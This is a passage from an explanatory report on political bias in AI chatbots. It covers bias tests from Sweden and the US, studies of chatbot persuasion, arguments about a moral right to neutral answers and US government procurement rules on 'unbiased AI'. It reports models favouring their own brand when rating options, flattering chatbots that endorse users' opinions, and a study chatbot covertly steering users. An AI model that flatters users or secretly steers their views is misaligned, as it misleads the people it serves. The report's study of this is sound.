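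"In favour" here means in favour of the proposal, which could come from the left or the right. The neutral prompts may also have encouraged agreement. Bruinsma and colleagues give the example of a request for an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro. A one-sided essay written in response is weak evidence of the model's opinion.

Their results on gender law support the same conclusion. They converted the five categories into scores from +2 (only for) to −2 (only against) and averaged them. The models other than Grok averaged +0.83 on introducing a third legal gender and +0.79 on repealing the Gender Recognition Act, although the two proposals are politically opposed. This looks more like a tendency to argue for whatever the prompt mentions than an ideology.

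Unlike the other models, Grok scored on the conservative side both times, with +1.92 on repealing the act and −0.46 on a third legal gender. Its answers were also more supportive than the other models' of deporting foreigners for minor offences and of making teachers and health workers report undocumented migrants. But even Grok's position depended on the task. Of its 74 usable texts on a third gender, 12 were for it, 25 were neutral and 37 were against.

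The researchers also compared these scores with the positions of Sweden's eight parliamentary parties. All six models were closest to the Social Democrats, a centre-left party and the country's largest, although Grok was almost as close to the centre-right Moderates. None of the differences between parties was statistically significant once the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. In Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), Bruinsma says the models often end up towards the middle of Swedish politics.

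The scoring method makes a position in the middle likely. The voter guides gave each party a position of −2, −1, 1 or 2 on every proposal, never 0. A model that wrote perfectly balanced texts would score 0 on every proposal, so its distance from a party would depend only on the strength of that party's positions. It would appear closest to the party with the mildest positions, whatever those were. A score near 0 can also come from one-sided texts that cancel out. The researchers had not finished checking Gemini's labels against human judgements when they released the paper.

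### Why the two results differ

The table sets the Post's results beside the Swedish ones for the five companies in both tests.

| Company | Post: answers with only left-leaning arguments | Sweden: proposals with mostly neutral texts, of 107 | Sweden: proposals with mostly one-sided support |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 80% (GPT-5.5) | 77 (GPT Chat Latest) | 2 |
| DeepSeek | 70% (V4 Pro) | 11 (V4 Pro) | 38 |
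| Anthropic | 43% (Opus 4.8) | 31 (Sonnet 4.6) | 21 |
| xAI | 40% (Grok 4.3) | 9 (Grok 4.3) | 50 |
| Google | 7% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 43 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 27 |

The two tests disagree mostly about OpenAI. DeepSeek's model, the same one in both tests, was often one-sided in both, so the Swedish test did not make every model look neutral. Google's models were comparatively balanced in both.

The results may differ partly because the researchers tested different OpenAI models. "GPT Chat Latest" is a label that OpenAI can move to a new version at any time, and here it referred to one from May 2026. If OpenAI tuned that version more carefully for balance than GPT-5.5, some of the gap reflects a real difference between the models, though neither test can show how much.

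The length and type of answer probably matter more. A model that tends to add qualifications has room for them in an answer of several hundred words, and a policy brief is expected to include them. But length can't be the whole explanation, because Westwood and colleagues asked for longer answers than the Post did, and Americans still rated OpenAI's models as the most slanted.

Whether a text counts as neutral also depends on the country. Bruinsma and colleagues took their writing tasks from an earlier American study, in which all the models leaned toward the Democrats. They point out that Sweden is generally further left than the United States on taxes and welfare. A text in favour of publicly funded health care could therefore be left-wing by American standards but unremarkable in Sweden.

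The definitions of neutrality also differ, but they do not explain the gap. Suppose a model says of the meat tax, "It would cut emissions. Critics say the state shouldn't tell people what to eat. Even so, Sweden should introduce it." The tests would treat this answer quite differently.

| Test | Likely verdict on the answer |
|---|---|
| Washington Post | Balanced, because it contains an argument from each side |
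| Bruinsma and colleagues | Mostly in favour, so not neutral |
| OpenAI | Marked down for stating an opinion as the model's own |
| Anthropic | No score until the model has answered a matching request from the other side |
| Westwood and colleagues | Whatever slant a sample of Americans sees in it |

The Post's rule is more lenient than the Swedish one because it requires only one opposing argument. It would probably have made GPT look even more balanced if applied to the Swedish texts. The length limit, the questions and the model are therefore more likely explanations for the 80% figure than the Post's definition of balance, which is not unusually strict.

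Both teams tested the models through developer interfaces (APIs), without the system prompt and other features of the ChatGPT app that the public uses. Lehr and colleagues found by accident how much this can matter. They gave GPT-4o lists of positive and negative words and asked it to match each word with "GPT" or the name of a competitor. In the ChatGPT app, its choices favoured GPT 90% of the time against Claude and 98% against Gemini. Through the API, the figures were 51% and 53%, close to chance. The researchers traced the difference to the app's instructions, which tell the model that it is ChatGPT. When they added that line through the API, the preference returned.

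### Does it help to tell a model to be neutral?

One line might also be enough to remove a bias. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall instructed models to take a neutral stance. People found the new answers less slanted, especially Republicans, and rated them as better. One of Google's models now gave strong arguments for both sides of the death penalty debate and noted that the states remained divided.

The neutral answers also used words such as "balance", "complex" and "sides" more often, so some of the improvement may come from a tone that people associate with fairness. An answer can call an issue complex and still give one side the better arguments, and a reader who sees only that answer may not notice.

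Lehr and colleagues tested neutrality instructions on a kind of bias that is harder to see. They posed as managers and asked models to rate job candidates, security software and a medical chatbot on a seven-point scale. In one version, the candidate praised GPT and dismissed Gemini, and in another the candidate did the reverse. They told the model in some runs that it was ChatGPT and in others that it was Gemini or Claude. The ratings favoured the option that matched the model's supposed identity 65.6% of the time, though the differences were usually less than a quarter of a point.

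The researchers then repeated half of these experiments with an instruction to be "neutral and unbiased". The bias stayed the same in five of the six and weakened slightly in the sixth. Overall, the ratings still favoured the matching option 64.9% of the time.

The two findings are compatible because "be neutral" suggests an obvious change to a political answer, adding the other side's arguments, but no particular change to a rating. When a model gives a candidate 5.2, nothing in that case alone shows that it would have given a similar candidate 5.0 for praising a competitor. The slant in GPT-5.5's critiques of Christianity and Islam was hard to spot for the same reason.

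A neutrality instruction is therefore likely to work well on missing viewpoints but poorly on unequal standards. This is an inference, because self-preference is not a political bias. It is consistent with Anthropic's report that its system prompt makes a substantial difference but does not reliably prevent one-sided answers. An instruction is still worth having, because it is easy to add and anyone can read it. But a developer who adds one should check the result with paired requests, as well as asking people whether single answers seem fair.

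### What a sound test must specify

A percentage of biased answers means little without the conditions that produced it. At a minimum, a test should state:

- The exact model, the date, and every instruction the model received before the question, including any limit on length.
- Who chose the questions and how much each one counts. Anthropic gave all its topics equal weight and concedes that an ideal test might give more to those the public cares about.
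- The country and language, and the baseline that defines the middle there.
- What counts as neutral, and whether the score shows the direction of a slant or only its size.
- How the test treats questions that evidence can settle. A test that rewards two sides on everything will reward false balance.
- Who graded the answers, and how often people from each side agreed with the grades.

The choice of task needs the same care, because a model that writes balanced essays may behave differently when someone asks for a decision. Miyazaki and Hall (2026), in *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, gave five models 36,300 invented voter profiles during Japan's 2026 general election and asked whom each voter should support. The voters' policy views changed the recommendations by 50 to 98 percentage points, far more than their age or other personal details did. All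 five models tended to recommend the Japanese Communist Party to voters with left-leaning views, a pattern that a test of essays would not have revealed.

Testers should also report what information the model had about the person asking. In most of these tests, the model received a single question and no information about the user, whereas regular users may have months of past conversations with a chatbot. Bruinsma and colleagues plan to study the effect of that history next. Törnberg and Schimmel's results suggest that the effect could be large, since one sentence about the asker's politics changed the answers.

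## Whether users have a moral right to neutral answers

Testing can show that a chatbot favours one side, but not that its developer owed users neutral answers. A person has a *moral right* to something if someone else owes it to them and would wrong them by withholding it, whatever the law says. Users could benefit from neutral answers without having a right to them, as they do from good restaurants.

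Arguments about biased AI involve three different rights, and a company could respect one of them while breaching another.

| Right | Who has the duty | What would breach it |
|---|---|---|
| To know about steering | Whoever steers the answers: the developer, a business that writes its own system prompt, or a government that gives orders | Hidden steering, such as the words OpenAI secretly added to DALL-E 2 prompts |
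| To choose or switch off the steering | The developer, and any government that controls which systems people can use | A fixed slant, with no setting to change it and no real alternative |
| To a neutral answer | Whoever controls the final answer, usually the developer | A one-sided answer to a disputed question, even with a clear label and a setting to change it |

Suppose a vegan charity runs a chatbot that argues for eating less meat, discloses this at the top of every answer, and lets users turn the advocacy off. The charity respects users' rights to know and to choose. It does something wrong only if every chatbot owes its users neutrality.

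Steering is hard to switch off. An operator can delete a system prompt, but post-training changes the model itself, and a model without post-training would make a poor assistant. In practice, a right to choose means a right to choose between kinds of steering, for instance by asking for the other side's case or switching to another chatbot.

### Thinking for oneself

Elgesem argued in *Search engines and the public use of reason* (2008) that search results are a kind of testimony about which pages are most relevant. He draws on Kant, who wanted people to think for themselves but accepted that they can learn from what others tell them, as when someone who has never been to Rome knows that it exists. But people need some way to judge the source of testimony, and users can't see how a search engine ranks its results.

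Elgesem concludes that search companies must publish their general policies and follow them, but need not publish their algorithms or be impartial. In the late 1990s, a search engine called GoTo sold the top places in its results to the highest bidders, and Elgesem sees nothing wrong with that as long as users knew. But Google tells users that its ordinary results contain no paid entries, so it would deceive them if it secretly sold a place there.

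Raz's account of personal autonomy leads to a similar result. He argued that to direct their own lives, people need independence from manipulation, an adequate range of options, and the mental abilities to use them. The need for independence supports a right to know when answers are being steered, and the need for options supports a right to choose. Neither requires every source of information to be neutral. Raz denied that even the state must be neutral between ways of life.

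A defender of neutral answers could reply that a label doesn't supply what a one-sided answer leaves out. Someone who learns that a chatbot favours a meat rule still hasn't heard the farmers' case. This matters most when people stop searching once they have an answer, and few people click on the sources beneath an AI summary. Still, a user who knows that something is missing can ask for it, so concern for independent thinking supports a right to know much better than it supports a right to neutrality.

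### How far chatbots change people's minds

Part of the case for neutrality depends on how much slanted answers influence people. Stray cites an experiment reported in *Hidden Persuaders* by Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024), in which 695 registered American voters each had a five-exchange conversation about Joe Biden and Donald Trump with Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 or GPT-4 Turbo. Another 240 wrote down their own thoughts instead. The researchers did not tell the models to persuade anyone, though Stray notes that they did ask for the models' "own subjective thoughts".

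Participants divided 100 points between the two candidates before and after the experiment. Those who had talked to a model gave Biden between 1.5 and 2.3 points more than the control group did, depending on the model. People who began at 50 moved most, to 54.2, while Biden's supporters did not move. Potter and colleagues also report that Biden's lead among the participants grew from 0.7% to 4.6%. This change looks larger because anyone who moved from 50 to 51 counts as a new Biden voter.

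*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul and Ibrahim, 2025) found a similar effect on policy questions. Voters who discussed an issue with a model moved an average of 3.5 percentage points toward that model's measured position. People who followed the news or knew chatbots well were no harder to influence.

In two larger projects published in 2025, researchers told the chatbots to persuade. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes experiments by Lin and colleagues in which more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the chatbot's candidate rose by about 2 to 3 points out of 100, and roughly a third of the effect remained a month later. By comparison, a realistic estimate is that political advertising shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point.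 The effect was above 10 points in a related experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, on which people presumably had weaker opinions.

The other project was much larger. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults each talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average. Under a typical set-up, people who talked to a persuasive chatbot agreed with its position 9.4 percentage points more than a control group. In a follow-up with GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the effect remained after a month.

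The chatbots persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point. The more persuasive chatbots were also less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift opinions by 15.9 points and make 22 checkable claims per conversation. About 30% of those claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% for the average set-up.

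Later work extends these results. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI was more persuasive than expert humans in a comparison that included four world-champion debaters. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that AI had sizable effects on political behaviour as well as opinions.

In all these experiments, however, the researchers arranged the political conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use a slanted chatbot for their own purposes. They built a chatbot service with web search, voice and a phone app, and paid 3,160 American voters to use it. After four weeks, they secretly instructed the chatbot to argue against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular payment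 from the government to everyone. They told it to do so only when the subject fitted naturally, such as in a conversation about jobs.

Eight weeks of the secret campaign moved people's views by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. At the end of the study, participants whose chatbot had been normal until then had a single openly persuasive conversation, which moved their views by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. If the question had been a ballot proposal, the secret campaign would have changed the vote by about 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero, and the open conversation would have changed it by 21 points.

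The secret campaign had few chances to work. The chatbot brought up basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never saw it mentioned. The rest usually saw only a passing remark. Even so, people in the targeted group were slightly more likely to find the chatbot biased and slightly less willing to recommend it.

These findings suggest that the worst fears about hidden slant are exaggerated, at least when the slant concerns a single issue and comes from an instruction in the system prompt. They are weaker evidence about a model with a general lean that answers a direct political question, because that user has raised the subject and wants to hear about it. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures for late September 2026, just before the US midterm elections. About 6% of American conversations with Claude touched on politics, policy or social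 issues, which is still a great many conversations for a widely used chatbot.

Small effects don't excuse secrecy, though. A shopkeeper who lies about a product wrongs the customer even if the customer doesn't believe the lie. The right to know about steering therefore doesn't depend on the size of the effect, but the case for a right to neutral answers partly does, because it appeals in part to the harm that slanted answers cause.

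### What a warning achieves

Telling people about steering can also reduce its influence. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) ran two experiments with 3,208 Americans, who each talked to a model set up to change their views. Some first read a short warning that developers or users can prompt models to persuade and that the answers may emphasise one side. The warning cut the change in people's views by about half and did not significantly reduce their trust in AI in general. In the second experiment, some people also learned which side the model would take, but this gave no detectable extra protection.

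Other evidence is less encouraging. *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024) describes experiments in which Democrats and Republicans discussed political decisions with slanted chatbots. According to the summary in *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), people's opinions and budget choices moved toward the chatbot's side even when it was not their own, and recognising the bias did little to prevent this. The two findings may be compatible, because a warning before the conversation puts people on their guard, while those who notice a slant by themselves may do so only after several arguments have influenced them.

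Warnings can also weaken the effect of accurate information. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had ChatGPT correct economic misconceptions held by 2,144 Americans, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some participants first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources from the opposing political side. In the strongest version, they also saw a picture of OpenAI's chief executive with a politician from the opposing party. This version made the corrections 28% less effective. Participants responded by writing more and arguing back rather than ignoring the chatbot.

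A right to know is therefore most useful if the notice is true and specific to the answer, like the one the Oversight Board recommends. A general warning on every answer would make people doubt good answers along with slanted ones, and they would probably soon stop reading it.

### Equal respect, from states to companies

Liberal philosophers have mostly argued for neutrality by the state. In Rawls's version, the state enforces its laws on citizens who reasonably disagree about religion and how to live, and it treats them as equals by justifying its most basic laws on grounds they could all accept. Patten defends neutrality of treatment as a way to give everyone a fair opportunity to live by their own values.

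These arguments don't transfer easily to companies. Google and OpenAI can't fine or imprison anyone who disagrees with an answer, and nobody has to pay for a chatbot whose views they reject, whereas taxpayers have to fund the state even if they reject its views. State neutrality also protects developers' freedom to express their own convictions. A duty of neutrality on every developer would take that freedom away, for example from a church that builds a chatbot to explain its teachings.

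A government department that answers citizens' questions through a chatbot owes them the same impartiality as it would in a printed leaflet. A government also can't avoid this duty by making private companies steer the answers, as China does. Chinese users have grounds to complain that their government has wronged them, even if the developer had little choice.

Ordinary companies also owe their customers equal respect, but this is closer to good service than to neutrality. A bookshop may stock mainly socialist books, but it shouldn't be rude to conservative customers or give them worse help. By the same reasoning, a company that offers a general assistant to everyone should help users on both sides equally well. When GPT-5.5 wrote a long critique of Christianity but only a narrow, hedged one of Islam, some users got worse help than others with the same kind of task. This reasoning supports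 a limited right to even-handed treatment, the kind Anthropic tests with paired requests. It doesn't show that users have a right to a balanced answer to a single question about meat.

### A few systems and very many users

Some companies may be large enough to have duties that a church or a bookshop lacks. In *Shaping the Web* (2000), Introna and Nissenbaum argued that search engines were a political issue as well as a technical one, and that they systematically favored some kinds of site and left out others, sometimes by design and sometimes by accident. They thought this conflicted with the values that had won the web so much support, and they doubted that the market would correct it. *Private Power, Public Interest* similarly describes search engines as gatekeepers whose decisions affect free expression and public knowledge, and asks whether the public needs protection from unaccountable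 power.

Critics thought this overstated what a search engine does. *Does Google shape what we know?* argues that Google only channels attention to material others have written, and that users' choices largely determine the results. Granka (2010) reassessed the concerns of 2000 and argued that changes in search technology called for a new way of measuring diversity online. The point about channelling was reasonable for a page of links but is much weaker for a chatbot, which writes the material itself.

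Influence over many users raises a concern that influence over a single reader does not. If a chatbot has 50 million users in one country and changes the vote of one in every 500, it moves 100,000 votes, all in the same direction. A thousand newspaper columnists might together change as many votes, but much of their influence cancels out because they disagree with each other. Stray's case for neutrality rests partly on this kind of concern. He thinks good arguments and true facts are not enough, because democracy also depends on who controls the process by which people decide.

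The columnists' influence cancels out because their views differ, not because each of them is neutral. Similarly, a dominant company could reduce its power over public opinion either by giving balanced answers or by letting people easily choose among different viewpoints. The argument from power therefore requires the company to do one or the other, and requires neutrality only where choice is missing or works badly.

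Users may have little real choice even when many companies compete. Americans of both parties saw a left slant in most of the leading models, so a user who switches may get much the same answer. Yet it is hard to say which company has done wrong, since none controls the market alone and none has a duty to become the conservative chatbot. A shared slant is a reason for governments or foundations to support alternatives, as many countries do with public broadcasting, but it doesn't give users a claim against any particular developer.

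### Companies that promise to be impartial

A company can also take on a duty of neutrality by promising it. xAI says Grok is committed to political neutrality, and OpenAI tells its models to be objective by default. Users who rely on such statements have a claim to what the company told them they would get. By contrast, Gab advertises the conservative principles behind its chatbot Arya, so a user who gets a conservative answer from it has no complaint of this kind.

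A company's promise of neutrality is the most direct basis for a right to neutral answers, because it doesn't require a theory of democracy or of company power. But the right lasts only as long as the promise, and a company could end it by announcing that its chatbot will now give opinions. The right is also only as precise as the promise. The previous tests showed that a model can be neutral by one company's definition and slanted by another's, so a company that wants people to rely on its claim should say which definition it means.

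Many users trust chatbots without having read any promise. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) cites research in which people saw chatbots as less biased than human sources and less intent on persuading them, and so were less resistant to views they disagreed with. Elgesem bases search companies' duties on this kind of trust. On this view, a company has duties even if its service is free and easy to leave, because millions of people rely on it. A developer that knows people take its chatbot for an impartial source has to make it one or correct the impression. Since correcting the impression would be enough, trust without a promise mainly supports the right to know.

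### Neutrality toward prejudice

One objection is that neutral answers would always present prejudice as a respectable view. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (Kazeev and Phan, 2026) makes a related case against training AI to reflect the values people actually hold. About 30% of adults worldwide believe that parents must physically punish children to raise them properly. Same-sex relations are a crime in 67 countries. In Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt, about nine in ten people say it is common to get a job through personal connections. Kazeev and Phan write that a model representing every group's majority view would give bias "a menu" rather than remove it.

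Kazeev and Phan propose that developers should train models to be competent within limits that no user or culture can change: factual accuracy, honesty and respect for the rule of law. Within these limits, models can adapt to local customs and present a range of reasonable views on questions such as how to weigh economic growth against conservation. Their objection therefore allows a neutral answer about a meat rule, but not neutrality between a fact and a falsehood, or between a bribe and an honest application.

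It is less clear that the floor excludes everything they want it to. They say a question is open to legitimate disagreement if no outside benchmark makes one side correct and neither side violates the floor. But they also say that values about matters such as gender roles have no outside benchmark. Someone could therefore defend a very unequal view of marriage without stating a false fact, lying or encouraging a crime, and by their rule a model should present that view as one option among several.

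Equal respect fills this gap better. If users are owed fair treatment because they are equals, the same principle can't require a model to be neutral about whether some of them are inferior. A model could still describe such views accurately to someone who asks what people believe. The principle limits the right to neutrality without abolishing it, though somebody must still decide where the limit falls. Kazeev and Phan want developers to publish their floor with reasons and let the affected communities challenge it. They also want models to tell users when a legal requirement has affected an answer, wherever the law allows.

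The need for accuracy also limits users' right to choose the answers they get. If users could switch off accuracy, a chatbot could tell them that vaccines cause the illnesses they prevent. It is reasonable for a developer to let users choose conservative or socialist commentary, but not to let them choose what the chatbot presents as fact.

### What users say they want

Some people prefer a chatbot with opinions. In a study by Potter and colleagues, participants talked with AI models about Biden and Trump, and one suggested afterward, "Try to have an AI that is not neutral." Others, including some Trump supporters whose support had weakened, were pleased with models that had leaned clearly toward Biden.

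*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed what 1,500 people from 75 countries wrote when a survey asked them how an AI model should behave. Although nobody had mentioned neutrality to them, 18% objected to AI that is biased or pushes a position on its users, and only about 1% wanted it. People rejected this trait more often than any other. Many said the decision should be left to the human.

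The 18% doesn't measure how many people favor neutrality, because most of the others didn't raise the subject and might have answered either way if asked. The answers averaged 40 words, and two people who sorted the same sample into categories agreed only moderately. The result does show that a fair number of people readily think of their dislike of being steered, and that hardly anyone asks to be steered.

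Those who objected disagreed about what the bias was. Some complained of a Western slant, some of a "woke/liberal" one, and some of a white, male, European one. Truthfulness was the most popular request, at 49%, but people meant different things by it. Some wanted the consensus of experts, others wanted all sides of the question, and a few wanted unpopular views they thought others were suppressing. A developer who satisfied one of these groups could therefore seem biased to another.

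Wanting neutral answers does not give people a right to them, any more than wanting free chatbots gives them a right to those. But users' expectations matter to the argument from reliance, because if almost nobody wants an advocate, a developer can hardly claim that people knew they were talking to one. People who do want an advocate can have one without weakening anyone else's claim to neutral answers, since people can generally waive a right that protects them. Someone who asks for answers in line with their religion, as one person in the survey did, is not wronged when the answers favour it.

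### Variety or neutrality

Variety among chatbots might protect users better than neutrality within each one. If every developer trained toward the same definition of neutral, a mistake in that definition would affect all users, and they would have nothing to compare it with. With several openly different systems, a fact that one leaves out is likely to appear in another. Companies would not need to agree on what counts as neutral, and churches, parties and campaign groups could build the chatbots they liked.

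The weakness of this proposal is that people have to use more than one system, or at least one that disagrees with them. A chatbot that disagrees with people does seem more likely to change their opinions than a balanced one. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), 83 people discussed a topic with a chatbot that was balanced, always disagreed with them or always agreed. Of those with the disagreeing chatbot, 59% changed their opinion, compared with 31% of those with the balanced one and 33% of those with the agreeing one. However, the groups had fewer than 30 people each, and a changed opinion isn't necessarily a better one.

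Many people, though, would probably not choose a chatbot that disagrees with them. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* cites a 2026 study in which flattering chatbots endorsed users' opinions almost 50% more often than other people did, and users trusted and preferred them. If the market offers a chatbot for every taste, the vegan and the cattle farmer could each end up talking to one that agrees with them.

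Neutrality matters most for people who never choose their chatbot or search engine. Many users keep whatever came with their phone and don't touch the settings, so they get the default answer. A widely used general assistant should therefore give balanced answers on disputed questions of value unless the user asks for something else. Users can claim this as a right from a government department or a company that has promised impartiality. Other large developers have a strong reason to provide balanced answers, though not a strict duty, and that reason becomes stronger as real alternatives become harder to find. The developer of a small, openly partisan chatbot should be truthful about what it is and ensure that its facts are accurate, but doesn't owe users the other side's case.

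## "Unbiased AI" as a condition of US government contracts

A government department that owes citizens impartial answers usually buys its chatbot from a private company, so it has to write impartiality into the contract. The US government has been trying to do this since 23 July 2025, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). The order tells federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality.

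### The order's two principles

*Truth-seeking* applies when a user asks for facts or analysis. The model must answer truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and indicate uncertainty where reliable information is missing or conflicting.

*Ideological neutrality* means that models must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers also must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into answers, unless those judgments are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user". A model may therefore write a socialist speech for a user who asks for one, and a developer may give its model a political instruction if users can easily find it.

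The order has no definition of "neutral", "partisan" or "ideological". It does explain what DEI includes in AI:

- suppressing or distorting facts about race or sex
- manipulating how a model represents races or sexes
- incorporating concepts such as critical race theory, "transgenderism", unconscious bias, intersectionality and systemic racism
- discriminating by race or sex

The executive order also describes three failures without naming the models. One model changed the race or sex of the Pope, Vikings and the Founding Fathers in pictures, as Google's Gemini did in 2024. Another refused to make pictures celebrating white people's achievements but made them for other races. A third told a user not to "misgender" someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. The historical pictures were false, and the refusals treated matching requests unequally. The answer about misgendering was a moral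 judgment that most people would probably find absurd, not a factual error.

If a vendor breaks the contract and does not fix the problem within a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the system. The order gives nobody else a right to enforce it against the government, so a citizen who gets a slanted answer from a government chatbot can't sue under it.

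### What vendors have to disclose

The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) had 120 days to tell agencies how to apply the order, and took about three weeks longer. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), issued on 11 December, repeats both principles but drops the words "such as DEI". It sets no neutrality test and no passing score. Instead, agencies must ask every vendor of a language model for four things:

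- a policy on acceptable uses
- a summary of the model, the system or its data, which often covers training, known risks and test scores
- guides for users
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles

Large developers typically write the policy, summary and guides anyway, so the minimum is easy to meet. An agency may ask for more, especially if the public will use the model. It can request the system prompt, the kinds of output that filters block, and any changes the vendor made to comply with another government's rules. It can also ask for the results and methods of the vendor's own bias tests. OMB gives the example of a test with pairs of political prompts, which is the method Anthropic uses.

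Hickok (2026), writing for Lawfare, criticised the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The first criticism is serious because different tests can give opposite results for the same company's models, so a vendor could report the test on which its model does best. OMB wants agencies to add the new terms to existing contracts where practicable, and at the latest before extending them.

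OMB tells agencies to make the disclosure requirements material to payment, so they can end a contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. The memo doesn't cover national security systems, though OMB encourages agencies to apply it there too. Agencies also don't have to apply it to models they get under a free, open-source licence. The memo expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

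Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The Department of Energy (2026) instructed its contracting staff in May to include the requirements in their planning and requests for bids.

### The General Services Administration's drafts

Many federal agencies buy goods and services through General Services Administration (GSA) contracts, so GSA's standard terms can affect a large share of government purchases. GSA published a draft AI clause on 6 March 2026. Fox Rothschild's *What GSA's New Draft AI Procurement Clause Could Mean for Your GSA* (2026) points out that GSA could add the clause to existing contracts as well as new ones.

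GSA's draft *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) copied most of the order's wording on neutrality but left out the exception for judgments that users request or can easily see. Taken literally, the draft could have put a contractor in breach if its model wrote a partisan speech at an official's request. It was more lenient than the order in requiring contractors to make only "commercial efforts" to comply. It would also have barred AI systems from refusing government requests because of the developer's discretionary policies, removing one way developers steer their models.

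GSA published a revision on 17 June in *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026). The table compares the drafts with the version now in force.

| Version | Ban on ideological steering | Government testing | Consequences for the contractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| March draft | No favouring of "ideological dogmas" such as DEI, and no intentional partisan or ideological judgments | GSA's own benchmarks, which it need not disclose | Suspension until the contractor fixes the problem, and reasonable removal costs after termination |
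| June draft | No favouring of "ideological dogma" in general | GSA's own benchmarks, which it discloses only if it penalises a contractor for bias | Suspension and removal costs, as in March |
| In force since 19 October | No explicit ban | Automated tests, including for "unsolicited ideological content" | Suspension at any time, and removal costs up to 25% of the affected order |

According to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*, the June draft also listed ways a slant could enter a model, including the choice of training data, fine-tuning, retrieved documents and system prompts. Listing training data made the ban harder to evade, but also made it harder to distinguish an inherited slant from a forbidden one.

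The June draft had separate terms for the companies that develop, operate and integrate a model, as Holland & Knight (2026) describe. Many of the objections concerned this division of responsibility. GSA received more than 75 comments, and Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, summarises several of them:

- The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a contractors' group, wrote that companies which only supply or run someone else's model cannot in general "guarantee model neutrality".
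- Palantir, which sells software platforms that run other companies' models, called it irrational to hold a platform responsible for models it does not control. It asked GSA to withdraw the rule.
- Nvidia objected that publishers of open models, who may have no dealings with the government, could not meet the obligations. Agencies would then be unable to use their models.

These arguments are mainly about who should be responsible. A reseller can change a model's system prompt but not the training that gave the model its political lean. This reasoning doesn't apply when a company such as OpenAI or Google sells its own model directly.

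### What remains in the version in force

At the end of September, GSA issued the clause as a *class deviation*, a change to its purchasing rules that it can use before completing the formal process for making a regulation. Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026) reports that the term "unbiased AI principles" had mostly disappeared, along with the ban on partisan or ideological judgments. The following requirements remain:

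- The contractor must use "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure the model to answer factual questions, to put accuracy and objectivity first, and to acknowledge uncertainty.
- The government may test the model for bias, truthfulness and "unsolicited ideological content", among other things.
- The contractor must report within seven days any material change that materially increases bias or makes answers less truthful.
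- On request, the contractor must supply documents and testing methods related to the "unbiased AI principles", although the clause no longer lists those principles.

Truth-seeking has therefore survived as a duty, while ideological neutrality is mostly something the government may test for.

The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* explains that the clause applies when the government buys a product in which a language model is an important feature and handles government data. The clause doesn't cover a contractor's purely internal use of AI. A contractor must report a material violation within 72 hours.

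If the government ends an order for cause, the cap limits what the contractor pays to remove the system. On a $2 million order, the contractor could owe at most $500,000. A slanted answer alone may not justify termination. A contractor that made reasonable efforts to keep its model accurate could argue that it met its duty even if the model failed a test for ideological content. But the government could still suspend the model, because it has reserved the right to do so at any time.

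Will's *‘Hallelujah’* (2026) takes its title from the reaction of Jessica Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law at George Washington University. Tillipman thought the cuts showed how "unworkable" the neutrality requirement was, both technically and as a contract term. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supported testing for bias but did not know what "unsolicited ideological content" meant. The word "unsolicited" seems to preserve the order's exception for views a user asks for, but it doesn't obviously protect views a developer has disclosed.

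GSA could soften its own clause but not the president's order. OMB's memo still directs agencies to include the principles in new contracts, so an agency that buys through GSA may have to add its own neutrality terms.

The Pentagon has prepared such terms. On 20 October, the day after GSA's clause took effect, the Pentagon's head of contracting policy, John Tenaglia, sent purchasing officials a memo stating that compliance with the White House's directives was mandatory. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes the three templates that came with the memo. Officials use one to choose which disclosures to require, another to tell bidders what documents to submit, and the third to word the contract itself. Officials may adapt all three to the risks of a particular purchase, so a company could face different neutrality terms for the same model depending on which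 office buys it.

### Disclosed steering and named ideas

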